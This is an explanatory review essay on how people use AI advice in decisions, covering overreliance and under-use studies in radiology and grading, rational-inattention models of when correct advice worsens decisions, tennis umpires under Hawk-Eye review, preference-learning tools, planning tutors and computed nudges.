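*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very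 experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

After ten correct suggestions from the AI, someone with no prior opinion about its accuracy should estimate a 1 in 12 chance that the next is wrong. The readers rated about one mammogram in five wrongly even when the AI's suggestion was right, and they were probably no better without help, so relying on it was reasonable at first. After those ten, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Experienced readers did better, which could be because they can check a mammogram more easily, because they have better grounds for preferring their own opinion, or both.

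*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which advice was so easy to check that effort could hardly matter. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the proposal too harsh (the fair mark was 8), while the others saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or to an algorithm, and each teacher then gave a mark.

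When the proposal was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 0.3 points, or 22%, further away. When the proposal was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference. The effect in the harsh case appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or rated their own technical skills highly, though the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

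Since the label didn't change the work of checking, the extra deference must come from what teachers thought of the source. A general belief that algorithms are accurate doesn't explain it, because that would have made teachers defer to lenient marks as well. They may have assumed that a strict algorithm had noticed something, or that leniency is a more typical mistake for a machine. Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the algorithm seem competent. Their evidence is weak, because teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both cases and gave those ratings after they had marked the exercise.

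The 1.4 points matter as much as the 0.3, because most of the error remained when teachers believed that a colleague had proposed the mark, as one would expect if people anchor on any number. If the experiment had tested only the AI label, the whole error would have looked like an effect of AI. The teachers also had nothing to lose by being wrong, since the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey regardless of the answers.

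### Good advice that people under-use

People can also give AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. In each case, the radiologists worked both with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

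The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The AI also helped them when they were unsure and made them less accurate when they were confident.

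Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together explain this pattern best. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Giving an AI's estimate too little weight only wastes part of the benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can leave a person worse off than if she had never seen the estimate. Suppose pneumonia is as likely as not before a scan, and a faint shadow on the scan makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. The radiologist notices the shadow. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 80%. Its report adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 80%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

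Neither error looks like a way of saving effort, since it would be easier for a radiologist to copy the AI's estimate, which was usually better than her own. Both are mistakes about what the advice is worth. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, assistance would be best for many more patients. The AI in the experiment was a 2019 image classifier, so the division of cases may differ for newer systems, but a better classifier would still be judging the same X-ray as the radiologist.

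### When people and AI do better together

These results raise doubts about complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

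| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – when the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |
| – tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| – tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. Combining them worked significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions, but the gain over the stronger one alone on creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Results did not differ significantly when the AI explained its advice or showed how confident it was. They varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular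 system.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters so much whether the person or the AI is better alone because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising the AI's mistakes. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues with two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI by itself.

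The accountant's model omits this problem because it assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the hotel task, someone who corrected a third of the AI's mistakes would gain 9 percentage points. If she also overruled 18% of its correct answers, she would lose 13 points and end at 69%, 4 points below the AI alone. More checking of the same quality would increase both the gain and the loss. For someone who can't tell good advice from bad, accepting all of it is easier and more accurate.

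In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision, so the results are mostly about people taking advice from AI. Three of the experiments instead divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but this estimate is too uncertain to count as evidence for dividing work this way. If the overall pattern still holds, a person's involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

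A 2026 reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, gives more reason for hope. Most of the experiments gave participants little feedback, such as the right answers, from which they could learn when the AI was reliable. People who got both explanations and feedback tended to do better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, while those who got explanations without feedback tended to do worse. These studies also differed in other ways, and the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

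If the result holds up, it is evidence that saving effort doesn't fully explain why people rely on AI advice. Being told the right answer afterwards shows a person how often the AI is wrong, and in which kinds of case, but doesn't make the next suggestion any easier to check. The physicians with the failing AI could have used this information to decide whether to doubt the AI or their own judgment.

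### Matching the remedy to the cause

Saving effort and trusting the AI can both explain why people rely on its advice, because anyone deciding how long to check the advice has to guess the AI's error rate. Saving effort is enough to explain the maze results and much of what happened in the meal experiment. It doesn't explain why the physicians gave up correct answers, the teachers deferred to a label and the radiologists counted the same evidence twice. Those people had wrong beliefs about the advice, even if some had been given good reasons for them.

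A remedy for one cause of overreliance may do nothing for the other. People in the maze studies accepted fewer wrong answers when they were offered a bonus for accuracy. But a physician who thinks the AI is 96% accurate will still think its answer is the more likely one when a patient's life depends on it, so higher stakes give her no reason to overrule it. She needs evidence about how the AI is performing now. An official who knows the error rate but has only 30 seconds for each file needs more time rather than training about automation bias.

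Most of these studies can't separate the two causes directly, because they don't record what error rate people expected. Buçinca et al. and Schlicker et al. asked participants how far they agreed that they trusted the system, but a score of 3.4 out of 5 can't be compared with an error rate of 10%. If researchers asked "How many of the next ten suggestions do you expect to be wrong?" and also recorded how long people spent on each one, they could calculate whether someone checked too little given the error rate they expected, or checked the right amount for that rate but was wrong about it.

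## Whether better advice leads to better decisions

Better advice does not always lead to better decisions, even when a person knows how often her AI adviser is wrong and weighs its advice correctly. It does if she decides as soon as she hears the advice, but many people can gather more information before deciding. A doctor can order another test, and an office worker can check a chatbot's answer against other sources. Advice changes how much of this work seems worth doing, and the final decision can be worse as a result.

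### Why free information shouldn't hurt

Someone who receives correct information free of charge can ignore it and act as she would have anyway. She changes her mind only when another action looks better given what she now knows. The information may lead to a worse result in a particular case, but it can't make her results worse on average.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, states the argument in terms of beliefs. If q is the probability that a patient is ill, the value of the doctor's best action a is

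V(q) = max over a of [q · u(a, ill) + (1 − q) · u(a, well)]

Suppose treating an ill patient is worth 10, treating a healthy one is worth −2 and doing nothing is worth 0 (invented figures). If a doctor puts the probability of illness, q, at 0.1, treatment is worth −0.8 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. A free test then raises q to 0.4 for a quarter of patients and lowers it to 0 for the rest. She treats the quarter with q = 0.4, which is worth 2.8 on average per patient treated, and her average across all patients rises to 0.7. The graph of V, the expected value of her best choice at each q, never bends downwards (it is convex), so spreading her beliefs out can raise that average but can't lower it.

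### Gross quality and net value

If the doctor can investigate further after the test, there are two ways to measure how well she does. Gross quality is the average payoff of her final decisions. Net value is gross quality minus the effort she put into gathering information. A rationally inattentive person maximises net value, so she will accept a slightly worse decision if it saves her enough effort.

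In the standard model, where a decision-maker's effort is proportional to the information she takes in, free advice can't lower her net value, because she could investigate exactly as before with no more effort. But the gross quality of her decisions can fall, because she may prefer to stop investigating early.

The right measure depends on who bears the effort. A patient lives with the treatment decision and gains nothing from the time the doctor saves. A hospital that uses that time to see other patients should count both the quality of the decision and the time saved.

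### Two possible answers

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, studied the simplest case, in which a person decides between yes and no and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A machine first gives her some free information, and she then chooses how much more to find out. Let μ be her probability that the right answer is yes, and write E for exp(1/λ), where λ is the price of information. She then answers yes with probability

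p = [μ · (E + 1) − 1] ÷ (E − 1)

At λ = 0.5, E is about 7.39. She says yes half the time if μ is 50% and about 76% of the time if μ is 70%. The formula reaches 100% when μ = E/(E + 1), or 88%. Above that, she always says yes, so she has no reason to look. Similarly, she always says no if μ is 12% or less.

When she looks, she also ends up 88% accurate, whatever probability between 12% and 88% she started with. She stops looking only when she is already at least 88% sure, so advice either leaves her accuracy at 88% or raises it. Boyacı and colleagues proved that neither her average accuracy nor her net value can fall.

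Other things can get worse. In an invented case, 10% of patients have a disease. A machine flags all of them and an equal number of healthy patients, so a flag raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. The table applies the model to this case at λ = 0.5.

| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90% | 97.6% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all patients | 10% | 1.2% |
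| False alarms, as a share of all patients | 0% | 1.2% |
| Average information she takes in | 0 | 0.07 |

Without the machine, she is sure enough to say no to every patient, but with it she has to examine the fifth of them it flags, and she sometimes gets those wrong. If information took half as much effort to acquire (λ = 0.25), she would examine patients even without the machine, and using it would cut her work from 0.23 to 0.12. Boyacı and colleagues point out that a highly accurate machine can increase a person's effort, and that this happens when she is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A manager who brings in such a tool to relieve overloaded staff could add to their work.

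### Three possible states

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) extends the guarantee and identifies its limits. With two possible states of the world, correct advice never lowers average gross quality, whatever the actions and payoffs and for a broad family of information costs. This is because there is only one question to investigate, so advice can't divert the decision-maker to a different one.

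With three states it can. In their example, a clinician decides whether to treat three kinds of patients. Treatment is worth 3 to severe patients (10% of the total), 1 to low-risk patients (30%), and −3 to the other 60%, who have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Not treating is always worth 0, and λ is 1.

1. Without AI, treating everyone would be worth −1.2 on average, so the clinician investigates before she decides. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average and her effort is 0.244, which leaves a net value of 0.120.
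2. An AI now identifies every severe patient without error. She treats the patients it flags and doesn't investigate them further.
3. Among the unflagged patients, one in three is low-risk and two in three would be harmed. Even a perfect investigation would gain only ⅓ per patient, and at this λ no investigation is worth the effort. She treats none of them.
4. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, and she spends no effort, so her net value is also 0.300.

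Net value has more than doubled, but gross quality has fallen by 17.6%. The next table shows where the loss comes from.

| Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 86% | 100% | +0.043 |
| Harmed by treatment | 1.4% | 0% | +0.026 |
| Low-risk | 44% | 0% | −0.133 |

Her investigations used to find both the severe patients and the low-risk patients who would benefit. The AI took over finding the severe patients, which was the more valuable purpose, and she stopped looking for the others because finding them wasn't worth the effort by itself. The low-risk patients she used to find are worse off, even though her reasoning was sound and the AI made no errors.

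The figures are invented, though Chen and colleagues show that small changes to them don't remove the loss. They also found a general test, which uses a graph of gross quality against the person's starting beliefs, allowing for how much she would choose to investigate from each one. If the graph is convex, no correct advice can lower gross quality, but if it isn't, some two-message signal like the severe-patient flag will. They also give an example, using a different measure of effort, in which advice lowers net value as well.

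### Attention moves to the wrong place

Many uses of AI advice, such as triage and content moderation, involve sorting cases into categories. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the standard cost of information, correct advice for these tasks never lowers gross quality if every category matters equally or if there are only three categories. It can lower gross quality when there are at least four categories with unequal stakes.

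In their example, 62% of cases are routine and about 13% fall into each of three urgent categories. A right answer is worth 5 in a routine case and 30 in an urgent one. Information takes a lot of effort to acquire (λ = 100). Without AI, guessing one of the urgent categories is worth 0.127 × 30 = 3.8 on average and guessing routine is worth 0.62 × 5 = 3.1, so the person never answers "routine" and puts all her attention into telling the urgent categories apart.

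For 80% of cases, the AI then raises the probability that the case is routine to 70%. Guessing "routine" is worth 3.5, compared with 3 for guessing any one urgent category, and she answers "routine" about 85% of the time. Her decisions on these cases are worth 3.59 on average. If she had kept concentrating on the urgent categories, her decisions would have been worth 3.63, but her effort would have been 0.32 instead of 0.09. Over all cases, gross quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567.

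That is a loss of 0.6%, far smaller than in the treatment example, and it occurs only when λ is more than three times the highest stake. The example is stronger evidence that the guarantee has a limit than that triage systems are doing harm. It also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The person gets more routine cases right but more urgent ones wrong, so her accuracy can rise while the value of her decisions falls.

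### More informative, then better

If advice does harm, making it more informative may help, but a small improvement may not be enough. Chen and colleagues proved that whenever some advice lowers gross quality, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which quality first falls and then rises.

The treatment example shows how the construction works. Suppose the AI reports whether a patient is severe for a randomly chosen half of patients and is silent about the rest. Gross quality is then 0.332, halfway between 0.364 without AI and 0.300 with the full flag. Now suppose the AI gives a complete diagnosis for some patients and only the flag for the rest. Complete diagnoses for everyone would raise quality to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, but about 21% of patients would need one just to bring quality back to the 0.364 achieved without AI.

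The theorem guarantees that such a series exists, but a real product might follow a different one. A developer who first adds the ability to recognise low-risk patients could avoid the fall. Still, a pilot study that finds worse decisions with an early version doesn't show that a better version would also fail, and a small gain in the AI's accuracy doesn't guarantee better decisions.

Making advice easier to understand can also lower the quality of decisions. If extracting information from the flag took the clinician more effort than getting the same amount by investigating, she would ignore the flag, and gross quality would stay at 0.364. When she can read the flag without effort, quality falls to 0.300. An explanation that takes less time to read may therefore lead to worse decisions, because it makes it easier to stop investigating.

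All of this depends on people making less effort when it benefits them less. In one experiment that Caplin and colleagues reanalysed, participants who counted correct equations were right more than 80% of the time even when the rewards were very small. People who check from habit or professional duty may be less likely to stop than the clinician in the model.

### Advice of unknown quality

Both models assume that the person knows exactly how reliable the advice is. Without this assumption, even the two-state guarantee fails. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely, λ is 0.5, and she believes the AI is right 96% of the time. Since 96% is above her stopping point of 88%, she accepts its answer without looking. If the AI is really right 60% of the time, her accuracy is 60%, compared with 88% without advice. If she had known the true figure, she would have looked and reached 88%, with slightly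 less effort than without advice.

The physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI were in this position, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover radiologists who count the same evidence twice, because in the models, people combine evidence correctly.

The models also describe a single decision. A person who uses the same tool every day can learn how good it is, but only if she checks some of its answers against the truth. A check that isn't worth the effort for today's patient may still be worthwhile because it helps her learn how reliable the tool is. Someone who weighs each check only by its benefit to the current case will check too rarely.

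### Tennis umpires under review

Laboratory tasks can't show whether professionals adjust their attention in this way when their reputation is at stake. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies tennis umpires before and after 2006, when top tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye, with an average error of 3.6 mm, showed whether the ball had landed in or out, and could overrule the umpire in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye had already recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare calls in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

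Being overruled is more embarrassing for an umpire who wrongly calls a ball out than for one who wrongly calls it in. After a wrong "in", play usually continues. A wrong "out" stops the point, and after a successful challenge the umpire has to decide whether to replay it or award it, which often angers somebody. An umpire who minds both mistakes equally should call a ball out when she is more than 50% sure. If she minds a wrong "out" twice as much, she should call it out only when she is more than two-thirds sure. In the 2024 version of the paper, Almog and colleagues used a rational-inattention model to estimate that review made umpires mind a wrong "out" roughly twice as much as a wrong "in".

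The calls shifted as predicted. Umpires called 49.0% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", up from 42.8%. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed just out, and fell by about 6 points on average for balls up to 40 mm inside the line. Within a match, umpires also became more likely to call close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call.

The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. Almog and colleagues first reported that the mistake rate fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points, but in a revised version of the paper they conclude that a fall of this size could be due to chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. There was no sign that umpires in general became careless because a machine could correct them.

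Players don't challenge every mistake, so review corrected only some of them. Wrong calls per 100 balls near the line still fell from 13.9 without review to 9.0 after corrections. The figure after corrections would have been 10.2 if the umpires had gone on calling as before, so the change in their calls reduced the total number of errors. Someone who thought a wrong "in" more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" would nevertheless consider that change harmful.

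The comparison has weaknesses. Nearly all the tournaments without review came earlier, and the researchers couldn't identify individual umpires. When they used only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and could be due to chance. Hawk-Eye also changed what a mistake meant for the umpire but gave no advice before the call, so the study doesn't test Chen and colleagues' theorems. It is still reasonable evidence that professionals respond to a machine by shifting their errors towards the kind that bothers them less. A designer who tracks only total errors could easily miss that shift.

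### Probabilities, a short list or a recommendation

A designer who can't change how accurate an AI is can still choose how much of its output to show. The fullest option is a calibrated probability for each possible answer, which means that answers given a probability of 30% turn out to be right 30% of the time. Each user can then apply her own costs. In a yes-or-no decision she should act when the probability is at least

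cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A decision-maker should act once the probability of the event reaches 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or 50% if the two are equally bad.

Alternatively, the system could weigh false alarms against misses itself and recommend only whether to act. Gans shows that, under certain conditions, full probabilities are at least as good as such recommendations for every user who can apply the right threshold. One reason is that a system trained with one fixed weighting may learn less. It can blur the difference between a 20% case and a 40% case, and nobody can recover that difference. Recommendations can be better when working with probabilities takes mental effort. A tired doctor who sees "15%" and thinks "unlikely" will miss cases that a recommendation to test would have caught. But the same recommendation would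 mislead a colleague for whom false alarms are as bad as misses.

Between the two is a short list of candidates. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, examine a popular way to produce one, which works like this for a list that should contain the right answer 90% of the time:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the AI didn't see in training.
2. For each case, record 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the right answer.
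3. Sort these scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose own score is at most 0.85, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

The method works even if the AI's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the known ones. A list of two diagnoses is easier for a person with little time to use than probabilities for forty.

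However, the 90% is an average over all cases, and the list may contain the right answer much less often for some kinds of patient. Hullman and colleagues also stress that a list doesn't tell the user how to choose within it. The basic method also ignores how harmful it would be to miss each diagnosis. Suppose the AI gives a skin photograph 55% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis and 10% for melanoma, and the list contains only eczema and psoriasis. A doctor who trusts the list will focus on telling those two apart, although missing a melanoma would do the most harm.

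Any of these formats can also lead people to stop searching too early, so Chen and colleagues recommend recording what people do after they receive advice as well as what they decide. A hospital that looked only at severe patients would find that the clinician with the AI flag had a perfect record. If it also counted the tests she ordered, it would find that she had stopped testing her other patients.

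## Interfaces and training built on models of human limits

Designers who expect people to judge inconsistently or stop searching early can plan for this from the start. But many systems that learn from people's choices are designed as if people know what they want and will want the same thing in the next round. Researchers followed one such system in a workplace for months, and it usually failed.

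### An optimiser that didn't converge

Ou, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (2022), built a tool for 3D artists, who often have to simplify a model by removing some of the polygons that make up its surface without spoiling its appearance. Nine settings control the process. Artists normally tune such settings by hand, but this tool tried to find good ones from ratings alone:

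1. The tool produces four simplified versions of the model, each with different settings.
2. The artist rates each version from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gives it 0 if its geometry is faulty.
3. The tool turns the ratings into comparisons. Ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 1 give six of them, such as "the third version is better than the first".
4. From all the comparisons so far, the tool estimates which settings the artist would like best and produces new versions.

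Two professional artists used the tool almost daily for three months and began 549 of these loops. They stopped 415 after the first four versions. The tool had ratings to learn from in the other 134, but only 16 of those (12%) ended with a version that satisfied the artist. In a laboratory study, 20 people, most of them with no experience of 3D work, simplified five easier models and were satisfied in 97 of 200 loops. The average rating clearly rose in only four of the 79 laboratory loops that lasted at least four rounds, though a test on so few rounds could easily miss a small rise.

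Interviews with the artists suggest why. One had given two identical versions of a head a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said his ratings depended on what he had seen before, he tended to call one version terrible in every round, and he sometimes changed his goal partway through. The other gave a 5 to a wheel with a broken back because the tool showed it from the front.

Comparisons protect the tool when an artist becomes stricter, because lowering every rating by a point leaves their order unchanged, but not when the artist's goal changes. If an artist first favours versions with few polygons and later favours detail, the tool looks for settings that fit both sets of judgements and may find some that suit neither goal. The new versions then influence the next ratings, so one inconsistent judgement can lead to others.

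Ou and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to anchoring, loss aversion and similar effects, but acknowledge that their data show only correlations. The algorithm may also have contributed. The 134 loops lasted about four rounds on average, so the tool had roughly 16 ratings from which to choose nine settings, which might have been too few even with a perfectly consistent artist. The study didn't compare the tool with tuning by hand, so it can't show whether the artists would have done better without it.

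Ou and colleagues suggest several changes to the interface. Artists could save good versions on a timeline and return to them, so they would have a fixed point of comparison and less fear of losing earlier work. The interface could show whether a new version was an exploration or a refinement of something they liked. It could also highlight changes since the last round, or occasionally repeat an old version to check whether its rating was stable. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers left testing them to later work. Repeating a version also requires another judgement from the artist, and a different rating could reflect either a slip or a new goal.

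### Experts are harder to satisfy

*The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023), a follow-up with 60 people, tested whether the person's expertise matters. Participants used similar tools to summarise text, improve the colours of photos and simplify 3D models. This time they could put a version under "I don't know" instead of inventing a preference. Novices reached the same quality as experts in fewer rounds and were more easily satisfied, while experts went on longer and remained less satisfied. The researchers had expected experts to get better results and to be happier with them.

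In Simon's terms, the novices had a lower aspiration level. A click on "I'm satisfied" depends on the person's standards as well as the quality of the result. This may partly explain why the professional artists accepted so few results while the laboratory participants accepted about half, although the artists' models were also harder. If a tool were judged by how soon users stopped, it would seem to work best for the people who knew least about the task.

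### Teaching people where to look first

Designers can respond to human limits by changing the interface or by changing how the person decides. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) took the second approach in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*. They built an automated tutor that computes the resource-rational strategy for a task and teaches it to people, which is a form of boosting.

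Participants moved a spider from the centre of a web to a corner in three steps, gaining or losing money at each stop. The amounts were hidden, but participants could pay $1 to reveal any one of them by clicking on the stop, which made their planning visible. They could gain or lose at most $4 at the first stop, at most $8 at the second, and either $24 or $48 at the last. The best strategy is to check the possible final stops first and, as soon as one shows a gain of $48, go there without checking any stops along the way.

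The tutor judged each click by

loss = value of the best available click − value of the click she made

where a click's value is the average payoff of her eventual decision, minus the price of this click and any later ones. Take a simplified case with two routes and only one click allowed. If she checks a final stop, half the time she finds a gain, worth $36 on average, and takes that route. Otherwise she takes the other route, which is worth $0 on average. The click is therefore worth 18 − 1 = $17. If she checks a first stop instead, where gains and losses of $2 and $4 are equally likely, the same reasoning gives 1.5 − 1 = $0.50. Her loss is $16.50. The tutor responds to a loss by making her wait before she can continue, and it highlights the clicks that would have been better.

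After training, everyone took a test without the tutor. On this test, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random, and 100 is the score for the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Practice alone | Feedback on moves | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 77 | 74 | 94 |
| Harder task with five steps | 58 | 57 | 75 |
| Harder task, a day later | 58 | 49 | 81 |
| Task with no obvious pattern (trained and tested) | 59 | 63 | 77 |
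| Planning a road trip | 44 | 49 | 52 |

People in the middle group heard only which way they should have gone, which is how training usually works. In the first test, they did no better than people who practised without feedback. The tutor's advantage in that test came entirely from teaching people to start at the end, which its students did in 98% of test rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups.

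The gain lasted for a day, the longest delay in these experiments, and carried over well to a harder version of the same kind of task. It carried over less well to the road trip, where participants looked up hotel prices along a route that had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so checking them first was again a good strategy. During training, nearly everyone in the tutor group had learned to start at the end, but they did so on only 46% of the road trips. They scored higher than people who had only practised, but their lead over the group with feedback on moves could be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues regard even this gain as an upper limit on what to expect outside the laboratory, because participants did both tasks in one online session and could guess that they were related.

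The experiments also lacked an obvious comparison group, people who simply read "check the final stops first" before starting. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that tested the two parts of the feedback, explanations and delays, separately. Participants scored 72 with explanations alone and 78 with delays alone, neither clearly different from the 76 for practice alone, while those who received both scored 88. Telling people the better click was therefore not enough, but those explanations came one click at a time, and a short lesson beforehand might have worked better.

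In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy where it had no particular advantage. They had learned a rule without learning when it applies. Ecological rationality has the same difficulty with how people choose a strategy from a toolbox. Callaway and colleagues think this problem should be solved before such tutors are used outside the laboratory.

One way around this problem is to give feedback on the real task. *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, 2024) describes a desktop program that does this for attention. The user states what she wants to work on, and the program gives negative feedback when she drifts and positive feedback when she returns. Callaway and colleagues suggest something similar for recruiters, with feedback on which facts about an applicant they look at first. The same idea could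 help someone who reviews AI output, if a program could tell that she reads the AI's summary before the document. But computing the best order requires a description of the task and its payoffs, which is much harder to write for a job application than for the spider's web task.

### Choosing what to make easy

A tutor requires practice, whereas a nudge can work on someone who has learned nothing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of American retirement plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. Designers usually choose nudges by intuition and then see whether they work. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, proposed computing them:

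1. Model how a person with limited time gathers information and decides.
2. List the changes that the designer could make, such as which facts to make easier to see.
3. State the goal as a quantity to maximise.
4. Search for the change that the model predicts will do best.

They tested the method on 150 people, who chose between six gambles with three possible payoffs each. Some payoffs were visible, and others took between one and four clicks to reveal. People lost one point per click. In every round, a program removed six of the required clicks. In half of the rounds, it spread the reduction over three payoffs at random. In the other half, it chose the reduction that would most improve the person's score after subtracting the points lost to clicking. Payoffs averaged about 75 points. Making a payoff near that average easier to reveal usually doesn't help, because seeing it wouldn't change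 the person's choice, whereas seeing an unusually high or low one might.

People earned 89.7 points a round with the computed nudges and 81.6 with the random ones. With the computed nudges, they chose better gambles and spent slightly less on clicks (3.5 points instead of 4.0).

However, random nudges are a weak baseline, and the program had a large advantage because it used the true value of every hidden payoff. A system with that information could simply have recommended the best gamble. The method would be more useful where a system has the facts about each option but lacks information about how much a particular person cares about them.

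Later experiments came closer to that situation. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), by Cherep, Maes and Singh, describes them and repeats them with language models. People chose between baskets of prizes and had to pay to see what was in them. In one experiment, the game revealed six facts at the start. Three were random. The other three were also random, or were the most extreme values, or were chosen using a model of human limits. Revealing the extreme values is roughly what a sensible designer might do without a model. *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), which first reported these experiments, found that nudges chosen using the model did better than such intuitive rules.

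But simple nudges can also be very effective. In another of the games, the default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each prize was worth to the player. Cherep and colleagues estimate that people earned 161 points without this default and 175 with it, compared with 150 for choosing at random. A designer can offer such a default without a theory of limited thinking, but a model could help predict whom it will harm, such as a player who cares about only one prize and accepts the default because checking takes effort.

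These were single sessions, and the method is not meant to teach. There is no reason to expect people to keep choosing better if the designer removes the nudge.

### Simulated users

Both the tutor and the computed nudges contain a small model of a person. The human-computer interaction researchers Antti Oulasvirta, Jussi Jokinen and Andrew Howes have argued that designers should use such models more widely, as simulated users for testing interfaces. The designer specifies a goal and some human limits, such as seeing sharply only where one is looking, forgetting things and taking time to move a hand. A learning program then finds the best way to pursue the goal within those limits, and the designer uses its behaviour to predict what people will do.

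Suppose a radiologist must compare an AI's measurement with an older one in another window (the figures are invented). Each trip takes 4 seconds, and on a quarter of trips she forgets the number and has to look again. She then needs 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 trips on average, or 5.3 seconds. With both numbers side by side, the check takes 1 second. Designers could use a simulated user to estimate this difference for hundreds of layouts before building any of them. The time a check takes matters because it helps determine whether people check at all.

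A simulation can mislead a designer if it leaves out a human limit that affects the result. A simulated artist who examined every model from all sides would have rated the broken wheel correctly, and the designer would not have learned that the front view hid the fault. Accurate predictions of glances and delays are useful, but it is harder to show that an interface chosen this way serves real people better than one from an experienced designer.

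Designers can instead learn the model of the person from data, which worked for choices between gambles once researchers had enough examples. Ho and Griffiths also describe how Agrawal and colleagues studied more than 10 million answers to questions about whom a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid a collision. They used an opaque model to find what a readable one was missing, and improved the readable one until it predicted about as well. A designer can learn more from the readable model because it shows which features people respond to. But designers need to predict how people will respond when an interface changes, and a model trained on choices made with the old interface may fail to do so.

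Language models are an appealing substitute because they can try any interface that can be described in words. Cherep and colleagues gave eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same games as people. Without a nudge, several models earned about as much as people, but the models looked for information differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without revealing anything, while GPT-4o Mini spent points to reveal far too much. With the default present, four models earned exactly the same average, 179.54 points, as expected if they accepted the default every time. Showing the models examples of human play made some of them search more like people but did not eliminate their sensitivity to nudges.

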